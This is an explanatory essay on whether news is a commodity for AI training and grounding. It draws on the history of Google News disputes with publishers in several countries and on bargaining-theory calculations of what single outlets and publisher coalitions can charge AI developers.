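# Is news a commodity for AI training? The Google News precedent and the bargaining power of publishers

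## The claim that news is a commodity, and how AI systems use news

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train their models on news articles and also fetch articles to answer questions about current events. News publishers want payment for both uses; some have signed licences and others have sued. ICLE, a US law-and-economics centre, points out that platforms and publishers have argued for years over the online use of news. The European Union responded to that earlier dispute with a press publishers' right, which covers online use of press articles but not links or very short extracts. The argument that news is a commodity also dates from the earlier dispute and has returned in the one over AI. A commodity is a good whose buyers do not care which seller supplies it, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of supplying one more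 unit.

For AI the argument runs like this:

1. Many outlets report the same event.
2. Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it.
3. An AI developer needs coverage of the event, and does not need it from any particular outlet.
4. So no single outlet can command a high price.

OpenAI set out most of the premises of the commodity argument in September 2026, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against it. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives the legal rule as “Nobody owns facts” and describes a user who has ChatGPT read “fifty sources” on hurricanes or House hearings and synthesize them. ChatGPT could probably do without any one of those sources. But OpenAI wants a ruling that it needs no permission, in which case it owes nothing, whatever the articles are worth. The commodity argument concerns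 a developer that needs or wants permission and can go to a competitor when a publisher asks for too much.

### What one outlet is worth

Suppose ten outlets report the winner of a town's mayoral election, all with the same figures. Their reports are close to perfect substitutes, meaning each can replace another with little or no loss to the user. If one outlet withdraws, a chatbot can still name the winner from the other nine. If all ten withdraw, it cannot, unless the town hall posts the count. An outlet's marginal value is what a buyer loses when that outlet alone withdraws, and the outlets' collective value is what the buyer loses when they all withdraw together.

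Let V(S) be what a developer gains from access to a set of outlets S, and let N be the full set. The marginal value of outlet i is V(N) − V(N without i), and the collective value is V(N) − V(no outlets). Suppose a correct answer about the election is worth 100 to the developer, which can get it from any of the ten outlets but nowhere else. The collective value is then 100, but each outlet's marginal value is 0, so a developer that paid every outlet its marginal value would pay nothing.

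Suppose that one newspaper spends eight months on land records and interviews and shows that the new mayor's company sold the town contaminated ground. On the morning of publication nobody else has the story, so its marginal value equals its collective value. By evening, nine competitors have rewritten the findings in their own words, which copyright allows, and a chatbot can answer from any of them. A developer can now replace the article, but would still need the newspaper for its documents, its quotations, the details that the rewrites left out, and whatever it finds next.

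The "cost of supplying one more unit" is also an awkward benchmark for news. The Times produces about half a million works a year at a cost of nearly $2 billion, a figure its chief executive gave in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is around $4,000 a work, while sending a finished article to one more developer costs almost nothing. A wheat farmer who sells at the cost of the next bushel at least recovers the cost of growing it, but a publisher that sells at the cost of the next copy recovers none of its spending on reporting.

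Bargaining also depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it has if no deal is made. A developer can use other outlets, use free sources such as Wikipedia, or take the pages without paying. A publisher keeps its readers and advertisers, and can look for other buyers, sue, or opt out. An opt-out is a publisher's refusal to have its pages collected or used. Publishers often state it in robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists where automated visitors may go but does not block them. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group that thinks AI training is generally lawful, reports in *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* that some AI firms ignore robots.txt and that others may use third-party scrapers or get stored copies elsewhere. In those cases, the opt-out does not weaken the developer's outside option.

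### Pretraining, fine-tuning and grounding

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of text, the model predicts each next fragment from those before it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make correct predictions more likely. The model keeps patterns and many facts, but only rarely whole passages. OpenAI told the court that it used its own datasets and a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's index of billions of web pages, and that it wanted a broad range of text rather than news in particular. However, PPC Land reports from the publishers' brief that OpenAI acquired a corpus of more than 1.8 million Times articles, nearly everything the paper published between January 1987 and June 2007. This suggests that OpenAI sought out at least one newspaper's archive, but it doesn't show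 whether its models would have been worse without it.

At this stage, the case against paying is stronger than the numbered argument suggests, because the developer needs a large amount of good text, not coverage of any particular event. A newspaper article therefore competes with encyclopedia entries, textbooks and court opinions as well as with articles from other newspapers.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make a model better at a particular task, such as summarising. Like pretraining, it changes the model itself. Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, a US research and advocacy group, argued in a 2024 brief that journalism suits fine-tuning because editors have already checked it and labelled it with useful metadata.

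A trained model alone has no information from after its last training text, a limit known as the knowledge cutoff. Grounding addresses this without changing the model, by fetching current documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. The usual technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links with short extracts called snippets. The software then requests the pages that look relevant, takes facts from several of them and writes one answer with links. OpenAI says that over 96 percent of the grounding copies that the publishers complain of were only search results with snippets, and that it never requested the articles behind them. This would be expected if several pages could usually supply the same facts, but the software may also have skipped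 some pages because they were irrelevant.

The third step of the argument applies here as written. Someone must have covered today's event, and an article about it competes with other reports of the same event published that day.

An archive and a supply of fresh articles are different goods. A publisher sells an archive for pretraining more or less once and cannot easily take it back after the developer has trained the model, but it can stop supplying fresh articles at any time. Much of the archive is also very old. OpenAI told the court that over 95 percent of the Times articles in the case predate November 2015 and two-thirds predate 1981, and called them "literally, old news". The market seems to be moving away from licensing for training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, sees training fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal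 about the future of publishing* (2026).

Still, archives are useful for grounding as well as training. Miso.ai, a start-up with its own answer service, told Radsch that 80 percent of its answers draw on material more than 30 days old, for context and background. That is one company's count on one product, and the figure would be lower for a service that gets more questions about breaking news. Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that AI companies, which have started to pay for content that shows up in answers, should also pay for the library behind those answers.

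### How an aggregator works

The precedent for AI systems' use of news is the news aggregator, a service that shows headlines, extracts and links from many outlets and produces no reporting of its own. Google News is the best-known example. Its software copies pages from news sites into an index, groups reports of the same event, and shows each report as a headline with a snippet and a link. Some readers find the headline and snippet enough, so the outlet loses their visits (the business-stealing effect). Others click through to an outlet they would not otherwise have visited (the readership-expansion effect). Publishers accepted being listed without payment in return for those visits. AI answers strain this arrangement because users get a finished text instead of a list to choose from. The publishers' brief cites figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company,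 showing that in 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025, according to the same figures, Google copied 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI copied 1,500.

### Who says what

AI executives mostly talk about publishers one at a time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Verge in September 2024 that individual creators and publishers “tend to overestimate the value of their specific content” (Robertson, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He said Meta would stop using their work if they told it to, and he did not expect this to change the results much. He made an exception for “certain partnerships” where content is “really important and valuable”. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim about the Times in January 2024: “We actually don’t need to train on their data” (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*).

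Ten days before that, OpenAI (2024) had written in a blog post that any one sector, news included, is “a tiny slice” of training data. This broader claim is about the collective value of news, not only the value of the Times. Radsch puts news and media at 13 percent of one large web collection that developers train on, which is not tiny, although the share of text in a collection does not measure what a model learns from it.

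Both men had reasons to talk the price down, and a threat to walk away is easy to make. What Altman volunteered the same week about what he would pay for is more telling. *Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024) reports him saying that when a user asks what happened at Davos today, OpenAI would like to show content from the Times or The Wall Street Journal, link to it and pay to do so, but that training on it was not a priority. OpenAI's failed talks with the Times had been about displaying current articles in this way. Google has also shifted a little. By June 2026 it accepted the need for a “new value exchange” with publishers and was exploring AI partnerships, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026).

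Publishers' groups dislike the premise that text is interchangeable. Kint (2026), the head of the trade group Digital Content Next, wrote in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* that the web “isn’t a vast undifferentiated thing”. He pointed to the publishers' allegation that OpenAI built its WebText dataset to favour pages that people had already selected for quality. If the allegation is right, it weakens the idea that any text will do for pretraining. It gives a single publisher much less support, because it distinguishes professional journalism from forum posts but not the Chicago Tribune from The Denver Post.

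Publishers often agree with the executives that a single publisher has little bargaining power. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, told the US Senate that individual publishers “cannot effectively challenge” the terms that big technology companies offer. Coffey (2024) blamed the market dominance of Google and Meta, whereas in the commodity argument the cause is competition from other publishers. In June 2026, A. G. Sulzberger, the Times's publisher, blamed the profession itself, calling it “too quiet, too passive and too fragmented” (Reuters Institute, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*).

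Radsch is more hopeful. Leverage "runs both ways", she wrote in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), because AI systems need a continuous supply of good human work, and an AI company that ruins the people who produce it will degrade its own product. She thinks publishers have more bargaining power than they act on. This may well be true of publishers as a group, but no single publisher can cut off the supply. Kint sees a similar problem among AI companies, which all gain if journalism survives but would each rather the others paid for it. Radsch also objects to separate prices for training and grounding, because a grounded answer is useless without a model that learned to write from publishers' text. That is a fair objection about past training, but a developer that already has the model only needs to buy new articles.

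In *AI, press and licensing*, Burns, Watson and colleagues (2024) at the research firm Enders Analysis judged that any one publisher's marginal contribution to training would be "tiny", even if publishers' content in general matters for good output. They thought publishers have most leverage over current material, and expected opinion pieces to fetch less than hard news and small publishers to miss out. They also thought the Associated Press, a news agency, got the first deal with OpenAI because it reports accurately, quickly and at scale. An agency's bare factual reports are about as close to a commodity as news gets. A buyer that wants events covered, and does not mind by whom, may still pay one supplier that covers nearly all of them, but then has little reason to pay many more.

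The technology analyst Evans argues in *Generative AI and intellectual property* that a model would still work if one company removed its content, “but not if everyone did”. The paragraph before this quotation weakens it as support for publishers. By “everyone” Evans means all the books and all the websites, and he thinks OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT without any newspapers and that it might not matter.

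### What would count for and against the claim

If news is a commodity, comparing articles should turn up several independent reports of most events and few facts that only one outlet has. Independence is difficult to judge. When nine outlets rewrite a tenth outlet's report, counting ten sources overstates how many could do the original reporting, and if the tenth outlet stops reporting, the other nine have nothing to rewrite.

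Withdrawals are a harder test of the claim. If news is a commodity, then when one outlet leaves an aggregator or a chatbot's search, users should behave much as they did before and rival outlets should gain its readers. When a developer leaves one outlet out of training, the model's scores should hardly change. A clear loss in either case would count against the claim, especially if it affected outlets with ordinary national coverage and not just those that cover what nobody else does, such as a town council or a specialist trade. In a law journal, Fagan (2026) asks the related policy question of when the loss of content threatens a model's performance and whether voluntary bargaining can prevent it.

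Removing all news at once tests its collective value. A large loss in performance would be compatible with the claim about single outlets, and would mean that publishers could gain a good deal by bargaining together. If the loss were small, they would have little to sell even as a group.

The prices developers pay for news are evidence of whether it is a commodity, but they are easy to misread. If news is a commodity, fees should be low and similar for outlets that cover the same events, and developers should do without the holdouts once they have signed enough suppliers. Large, lasting gaps in fees between such outlets would be evidence against this view. But fees could also be low because the law lets developers take articles for free, and a high fee may pay to settle a lawsuit rather than for the articles. Comparisons are therefore useful when the legal position is the same, for instance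 between the fees one developer pays to several outlets in the same country.

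## How Google News and publishers have bargained since 2002

Google opened Google News in September 2002 with headlines from about 4,000 news sites. It did not ask the sites for permission or pay them. A site could keep Google's software out with its robots.txt file, so each publisher could choose between an unpaid listing and no listing. Most disputes since then have been about adding a third choice, a listing that Google pays for.

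In some of these disputes a single publisher or a group of publishers held out, and in others a state tried to make Google pay. Apart from news agencies, publishers have won very little from Google without a state's backing.

Bargaining power also depended on which Google product was in dispute. Google News is a small service that carried no advertising for its first six years. Google Search is the company's main business and a large source of readers for many news sites. Google loses little by closing Google News in a country, while few publishers can do without Search.

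### Agencies and newspapers that acted alone

News agencies were the first to get Google to pay for news. They sell their reports to other outlets, so the free visits Google offered were worth little to them. The French agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sued Google in Washington in March 2005 for at least $17.5 million over the use of AFP's headlines, photographs and opening lines. Google said it would remove AFP's material, which was difficult because AFP's customers published the same reports on their own sites. The two settled in April 2007 with a licence and kept the price secret. The Associated Press (AP), the largest American agency, never sued, but Google confirmed in August 2006 that it had agreed to pay AP too.

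In August 2007 Google began hosting full reports from AP, AFP and the British and Canadian national agencies on its own pages. When dozens of newspapers had reprinted an agency report, Google News could now show the agency's version and drop the copies. Newspapers that relied on reprints lost visits and had no claim to payment, since the words were not theirs. The commodity argument fits those newspapers well but the agencies less well, since Google licensed both AP and AFP even though they cover many of the same world events. But Google was also buying the right to host whole articles, which it could not plausibly take for free. In December 2009, as AP's contract neared its end, Google stopped adding new AP reports for several weeks, and Google News continued with its other suppliers. The two sides renewed in August 2010 and again did not disclose the price.

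Newspapers had less to sell. In November 2009 Rupert Murdoch, whose company News Corp owned The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, said he would probably remove his papers from Google's results once they charged readers. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had discussed paying News Corp to leave Google for Bing. Such a deal would have given a single publisher a real alternative to Google, but none followed. Google made a small concession by letting publishers with paywalls limit each reader to five free articles a day through Google. The Times shut search engines out of its articles in 2010, but two years later it let Google show the opening sentences again.

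### Groups of newspapers in Belgium, Brazil and Germany

The Belgian case is the clearest example of publishers who won in court but still could not get Google to pay for their articles. Copiepresse, which manages rights for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google for copyright infringement. In September 2006 a Brussels court ordered Google to remove the papers' articles or pay €1 million a day. The court confirmed the infringement in February 2007 but cut the penalty to €25,000 a day, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2011. That July Google dropped the newspapers from ordinary Search as well as Google News, saying the judgment left it no choice. The papers called this retaliation. Within days they gave Google permission to list them in Search, and Google put them back.

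Google and the publishers settled in December 2012. Google covered the publishers' legal costs and agreed to buy advertising in their papers, but insisted that it was not paying for content. The court had given the newspapers the right to be left out of Google's results, but they turned out to need to appear in Search more than Google needed to include them.

Brazil's newspapers tried a more limited boycott. By 2012, all 154 members of the national newspaper association, with about 90 percent of the country's circulation, had left Google News because Google would not pay, but they stayed in Search. The boycott did the papers little enough harm that they could sustain it, but it also did little harm to Google, which kept refusing to pay.

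In March 2013 the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, gave press publishers a new right over online extracts of their articles, which took effect in August. A late amendment exempted "individual words or very short text excerpts" but set no length limit. Google then asked publishers to confirm that they wanted to stay in Google News without being paid, and most did, including some that had lobbied for the law.

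In 2014 a group that included Axel Springer, the publisher of Bild and Die Welt, tried again through VG Media, a collecting society that licenses rights on behalf of many owners. VG Media asked for up to 11 percent of Google's relevant revenue. It also complained to the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, which declined to act. Google announced in October that it would show only headlines for VG Media's members, without snippets or pictures. Most members granted Google a free licence by the end of the month. Axel Springer withheld the licence for four sites, including Die Welt's, but granted it on 5 November after about two weeks, citing a steep fall in visits from Google.

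VG Media was large, but Spiegel Online, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and others did not belong to it. A reader who saw Die Welt's bare headline could click on a fuller result from a competitor just below. So the German episode shows what happens when many outlets refuse but good substitutes remain, which is a weaker test than if all outlets had withdrawn together. In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held the German law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

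### Spain's compulsory fee

Spain's parliament tried to prevent a repeat of the German outcome. Its law of autumn 2014 entitled publishers to a fee from aggregators and did not let them waive it, so Google could not collect free licences from one publisher after another. In effect, the law made all Spanish outlets refuse free licences together, including any that wanted to grant them.

Google announced in December 2014 that it would close Google News in Spain, and did so on 16 December, two weeks before the law took effect, so it paid nothing. The newspaper association that had lobbied for the fee asked the authorities to prevent the closure. Ordinary Search, which the law largely exempted, continued to link to Spanish newspapers. Google News returned in June 2022, after Spain had replaced the compulsory fee with rules that let publishers make their own deals.

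Google's exit suggests that Spanish news as a whole was worth less to Google News than, roughly, the expected fee plus whatever Google thought it would lose if other countries copied Spain. It is little evidence of how much news is worth to Search. The ban on waivers also hurt publishers with small readerships, which might gladly have let Google use their snippets for free so that readers could find them.

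### France: a right to payment and an order to negotiate

France had already shown that a credible threat of legislation could get publishers money. In 2012 its government backed publishers who wanted a law requiring payment for links, and Google warned that it would stop listing French media if the law passed. In February 2013 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and President François Hollande signed a compromise under which Google put €60 million into a fund for digital projects at French publishers, without a law or any official payment for articles.

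The EU's 2019 copyright directive then created the press publishers' right, and France became the first country to adopt it that July. Google responded much as it had in Germany, saying it would show French publishers' articles without extracts unless they allowed extracts for free, and most of them agreed.

In April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that Google, which handled around 90 percent of French searches, had probably abused its dominant position by imposing a price of zero on all publishers. It ordered Google to negotiate in good faith, to make an offer of payment, and not to change how it displayed or ranked the publishers' articles during the talks. The last condition mattered most because Google had won in Belgium and Germany by removing or shrinking listings. The Paris appeal court upheld the order in October 2020.

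Google signed a framework agreement with an alliance of French newspapers in January 2021. Reuters, which saw the documents, reported that Google would pay 121 publications a total of $22 million a year for three years, plus $10 million to end their claims. Le Monde was to get $1.3 million a year and La Voix de la Haute-Marne, a small local paper, $13,741. The formula used a publication's web traffic, how much it published and how much it covered politics and general news, but not whether other publications had the same stories. The only paper covering a district could therefore receive very little, even though its marginal value to readers there may be high.

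The authority thought that Google had still not negotiated properly and fined it €500 million in July 2021, nearly eight times what Google had promised the newspaper alliance over three years. AFP signed a five-year deal with Google that November. In June 2022 Google made binding commitments to give publishers the data they needed to judge an offer, make the offer within three months, and let an arbitrator set the sum if talks failed. The authority fined Google another €250 million in March 2024 for breaching those commitments, partly over its chatbot.

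Germany adopted the same EU right without an order like the French one, and publishers and Google remained far apart there. Corint Media, formerly VG Media, asked Google for €420 million for 2022, and Google offered €3.2 million.

### Australia: from a threat of arbitration to a levy

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in February 2021, allowed the treasurer to designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with registered news businesses. The code set no fee and created no new copyright. If talks failed, arbitrators would choose one of the two sides' final offers and could not set an amount in between. A platform that offered nothing would therefore risk having to pay whatever the publisher had asked for.

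In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw Search from Australia. Microsoft offered to fill the gap with Bing, the government did not retreat, and Google stayed. By mid-February, Google had reached deals with several of the country's largest media companies. Formally, it was paying for articles in News Showcase, a new product in which publishers curate panels of their own stories. Fortune (2021) reported that the media researcher James Meese thought Google was paying “over and above market value to secure deals that specifically exclude Google Search”. Some companies reportedly got more than they had expected from the code.

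Facebook, now Meta, resisted the government more successfully. On 18 February it blocked news for Australian users, along with the pages of some health and emergency services. Five days later the government agreed to amendments, including one that required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it under the code. Facebook restored news and signed deals of its own. The treasurer never designated any platform, so all the money came from contracts that the platforms signed to keep the code from applying to them.

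The contracts were confidential, and estimates of their total vary. B&T, an Australian trade magazine, estimated Google's deals at around A$130 million and Meta's at around A$70 million. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, told parliament that the 2021 deals were worth at least A$250 million. Google had said in 2020 that it earned only about A$10 million a year from advertisements beside news searches in Australia. Peter Costello, the chairman of the media company Nine, had wanted the platforms to pay A$600 million a year. Google's figure leaves out users who come for news and stay for other searches, and Costello's was a share of all advertising, so neither is a good measure of what news was worth.

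Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its contracts when they ran out, saying that news was less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The government's only recourse under the code was to designate Meta, which Meta could escape by blocking news again. Google did renew with many publishers, but on shorter terms. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, reported one-year deals where many earlier ones had run for three or five, while the government's replacement for the code was delayed. Meta would not discuss deals until the government had settled the new law, according to Capital Brief. By the time of the renewals, the threat of arbitration was less believable than in 2021, while Australian news had not lost enough of its usefulness to Google to explain the shorter terms.

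According to the ATO, Australia's tax office, the replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive, passed on 20 August 2026, came into force a week later and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. The law charges large platforms 2.75 percent of their Australian digital advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news, and lets them reduce the charge by making deals with publishers. The Australian Government says this closes a loophole, since platforms can no longer avoid paying by withdrawing news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, lists those four services as the ones in scope.

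KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

- The charge applies to groups with more than A$250 million of such revenue and a search service with over 10 million monthly Australian users or a social media service with over 5 million.
- Each dollar that a platform pays a large news group takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium one takes off A$2.
- No single news group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.
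- A platform gets no reduction at all unless it has new deals with at least eight groups.

A platform with A$1 billion of relevant revenue owes A$27.5 million, or it can clear the debt with about A$18.3 million in deals with large groups. A deal with any one of those groups can offset at most A$6.9 million, which takes a payment of about A$4.6 million. The platform has reason to pay that sum even if it has no use for the group's articles. The law therefore fixes roughly how much the platform spends, but leaves the platform and publishers to bargain over how the money is divided. Since the platform needs only eight groups and can choose which, publishers still compete with each other for deals, much as they would if news were a commodity.

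Publishers may still receive money if a platform refuses to deal. JWS (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the government will distribute whatever it collects, mainly according to how many journalists and editors each newsroom employs, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-community outlets. Ten percent may go to grants. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) calls the distribution model entirely novel. But if Google offsets its whole charge through deals with a few publishers, it leaves nothing for the government to distribute to the others.

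The government seems to have chosen a total first and then set the rate to reach it. When it narrowed the base from all revenue to advertising revenue, it raised the rate from 2.25 to 2.5 percent so that the media would get the same amount, ministers said in a press conference published by the Australian Government. The rate later rose to its final level of 2.75 percent. Henderson cited a Treasury estimate of A$200–250 million a year and complained that this might be less than publishers got in 2021.

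By late 2026 the levy was law, but its survival depended partly on the US government. Meta had argued in June that the levy breached Australia's free-trade agreement with the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The day after the vote, when an interviewer asked about calls for an American trade investigation, the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said the policy would stand up to one and that "we don't want to raise any funds from this measure" (Australian Treasury, 2026, *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC*). The levy covers search engines that use a language model to summarise results, but KPMG notes that it leaves out stand-alone AI services that answer without searching the internet.

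### Canada: Google pays and Meta leaves

Canada's Online News Act became law on 22 June 2023. Like the Australian code, it used the threat of arbitration, but it applied to any platform that met set criteria, without a minister having to designate it. Google and Meta both said they would remove news, but only Meta did, blocking it on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023. This ended Meta's obligations under the Act, which applied only to platforms that carried news.

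That November, Google agreed with the government to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation. Two months earlier, officials had estimated that their draft rules would cost Google C$172 million and Meta C$62 million, so Google's threat probably got it a discount. Google also gained certainty, because it pays one sum to one body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, and need not bargain with each publisher. In October 2024 the CRTC (2024), Canada's communications regulator, cleared the way for the payments by approving an exemption from the Act. The CRTC's formal decision set the exemption at five years. Google had made payment conditional on that exemption in *How we're moving forward with the Canadian news ecosystem*.

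The Collective paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses for the first year and in January 2026 received C$102 million for the second, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. It planned to open claims for a third round in October 2026, according to MagsBC's *Canadian Journalism Collective*. To qualify, an outlet must produce original general-interest news, and the Collective calculates each outlet's reporting hours, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Google’s funding for Canadian news publishers is split*. Like the Australian pool, this rewards the work of reporting, and an outlet gets no extra money for an exclusive story.

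Meta was still blocking news in Canada in early December 2026, though some gets through. Rachel Curran, its Canadian policy director, told Politico in November that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year as part of a trade agreement between Canada and the United States. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes her remarks and interprets them as a pressure tactic. Under the rumoured terms, Meta would be exempt from the Act and pay nothing under it, then seek licences for its AI products from Canadian outlets of its choosing, according to the media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*. These terms come from one anonymous source. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss any talks (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*).

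In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a 2 December letter to Miller, the large Canadian union Unifor argues that any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. The government may be losing interest in making platforms pay at all. Geist's *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026) counts about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed public support for culture and news in the 2026 budget and concludes that taxpayers have largely replaced the platforms as the source of money.

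### Whether the money followed the news or the law

Google argues that it was doing publishers a favour, because it sends them readers to whom they can show advertisements or sell subscriptions, and charges nothing. One of its managers in Brazil compared the newspapers' demand to a restaurant taxing the cab driver who brings it tourists. Deloitte, in a study Google commissioned, valued the visits Google sent to Australian publishers in 2018 at A$218 million, far more than the A$10 million Google said it earned from news searches. Publishers' behaviour somewhat supports Google's argument. The Belgian papers quickly returned to Search without payment, and so did Axel Springer, which had lobbied harder than most for the German law.

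Publishers accept that the visits are valuable, but argue that a newspaper's consent to a price of zero does not show that zero is fair. If one company controls most searches, a newspaper that leaves loses those readers to competitors and has no comparable alternative. France's competition authority largely accepted this argument. Competition from other publishers probably mattered as well, because Google lost little when a

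newspaper left if others could replace it.

The size and timing of Google's payments suggest that they depended on the law. Per inhabitant, Google paid about A$5 a year in Australia, based on an estimated total of A$130 million, and its Canadian payment is about C$2.50. The French newspaper agreement came to roughly 33 US cents per inhabitant, although that excludes AFP and other separate deals. In Spain, Google closed its news service and paid nothing under the 2014 law. Differences in how useful each country's news is cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. Within a country, payments did vary by outlet, as between Le Monde and La Voix de la Haute-Marne, but the formula there tracked the outlet's size.

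The law still could not make a platform pay more than news was worth to it. Faced with similar demands in Canada, Meta gave up all professional news, while Google paid to keep it. News as a whole was apparently worth less to Facebook and Instagram than the C$62 million a year that officials expected Meta to pay, and at least C$100 million to Google Search. Both figures are rough because each company was also considering the precedent for larger countries, and Google had another reason to avoid a fight while competition authorities were investigating its search business.

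## Economic theory: what one outlet can charge when others cover the same event

In the mayoral election example, suppose coverage is worth V to a developer and n outlets have the same report, any one of which is enough. If only one outlet has the report, its marginal value is V. If two or more have it, each outlet's marginal value is 0, although their collective value is still V.

If the outlets compete on price, they earn almost nothing. An outlet that asks for 5 loses the sale to one that asks for 4, which loses it to one that asks for 3, until the price falls to the cost of sending a copy. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

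### Dividing the value between the developer and the outlets

Outlets do not always undercut each other, and a developer may prefer a quick deal to a long search for the lowest price. The Shapley value is a less extreme rule for dividing the money. It gives each player the value that player adds by joining the deal, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

The developer is one of the players, because in this example the articles earn nothing without it. A developer and two outlets can arrive in six orders. The deal is worth nothing until the developer and at least one outlet have both arrived, and whoever completes that pair receives V. The developer completes it in the four orders where it arrives second or third, and each outlet completes it in one of the other two. So the developer gets two-thirds of V and each outlet gets a sixth.

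With n outlets, an outlet adds V only if the developer arrives first and that outlet arrives second. The developer arrives first with probability 1/(n+1), and this outlet then comes next with probability 1/n. Each outlet therefore gets V/(n(n+1)), and the developer gets the rest, nV/(n+1). If the outlets bargain as one, there are only two players, who get half each. For V = 100 this gives:

| Sellers | Developer gets | Each outlet gets | All outlets get |
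|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two outlets, separately | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Ten outlets, separately | 90.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Ten outlets, as one | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Ten outlets that bargain separately get V/110 each. If they bargain as a group, they get V/20 each, five and a half times as much for the same articles. Even V/110 may overestimate what separate outlets would get, since the developer can refuse that price and buy from an outlet that accepts less.

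Free sources reduce the amount to be divided. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes public datasets as substitutes that hold down prices in private markets, and points out that the value of data depends on what the buyer already has. If the town hall's website already gives the developer 60 of the 100, the outlets are bargaining over the remaining 40.

Outlets can at least sell the same report to every developer, so with five developers an outlet collects its small fee five times. But developers have little reason to bid against each other, because one company's crawler can read a page without keeping the others out. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) contrasts crawling with search advertising, where an auction works because advertisers compete for a limited number of slots.

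### Exclusive reporting

Suppose that ten outlets together are worth 100 units to the developer. Each can supply the same 80 units of this value, plus 2 units that no other outlet has. If one outlet withdraws, the developer loses 2 units. If the developer pays every outlet its marginal value, it pays 20 in total. All of that payment is for exclusive reporting, which makes up a fifth of the total value.

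An outlet that bargains alone can't get more than the 2 units its exclusives are worth, because at any higher price the developer would do better without it. It may well get less. Under the Shapley rule, it splits the value of its exclusives equally with the developer, so it gets 1 unit for them, plus 0.73 for the common coverage. The ten outlets then get about 17 in total, far less than the 50 they could get as one seller. An outlet with no exclusives gets only the 0.73.

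These calculations work best for grounding, where the developer needs particular facts. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) write in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that in pretraining, the marginal value of a single work is often close to zero, even if nobody else has published anything like it. They think developers usually buy a whole collection for training, or access to one, and that its price depends on things like curation, exclusivity and how recent the material is. A newspaper's archive of a century of articles can therefore be worth buying even if no single article is.

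A fair share for training is also hard to calculate. In principle, the developer would have to train a model on every combination of sources, which is 1,024 combinations for ten outlets. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes royalties based on the Shapley value and discusses shortcuts that avoid most of this retraining. But according to the paper, the method should work best with a handful of large owners. A very small source would get a tiny royalty, and the amount would be noisy because two training runs on the same data do not produce identical models.

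### Why joint refusals fall apart

Bargaining as one raises each outlet's payment from 0.9 to 5 in the example with identical reports, but an outlet can get even more by selling on its own while the others stay together. If one outlet leaves and the other nine still bargain as a group, the developer faces two sellers, and the Shapley formula gives each seller 16.7. The outlet that left keeps all of its 16.7, while the nine share theirs and get about 1.9 each. A second outlet would then gain by leaving too, since it would get 8.3 alone. Outlets gain by leaving whatever the size of the group, until all ten sell separately for 0.9 each.

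This is a free-rider problem, because the outlet that leaves the group profits from the others' refusal. An outlet has less reason to leave if it expects the others to respond by cutting their price, but it still gains if it can sign a contract before they respond, for example by selling its report for 40 while the group is asking for 50.

Similar reasoning explains why Axel Springer gave in to Google in 2014. *Economics of News Aggregators* (Jeon, 2018) argues that a split between publishers that allow snippets and publishers that refuse them is hard to sustain. All newspapers might prefer short snippets, which leave readers wanting to click, but each can take clicks from competitors by permitting a longer one.

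Creators face a related choice when a platform wants their work for its own AI. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that pays part of its AI revenue to creators who agree to share their work. The conditions under which all creators agree are connected to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

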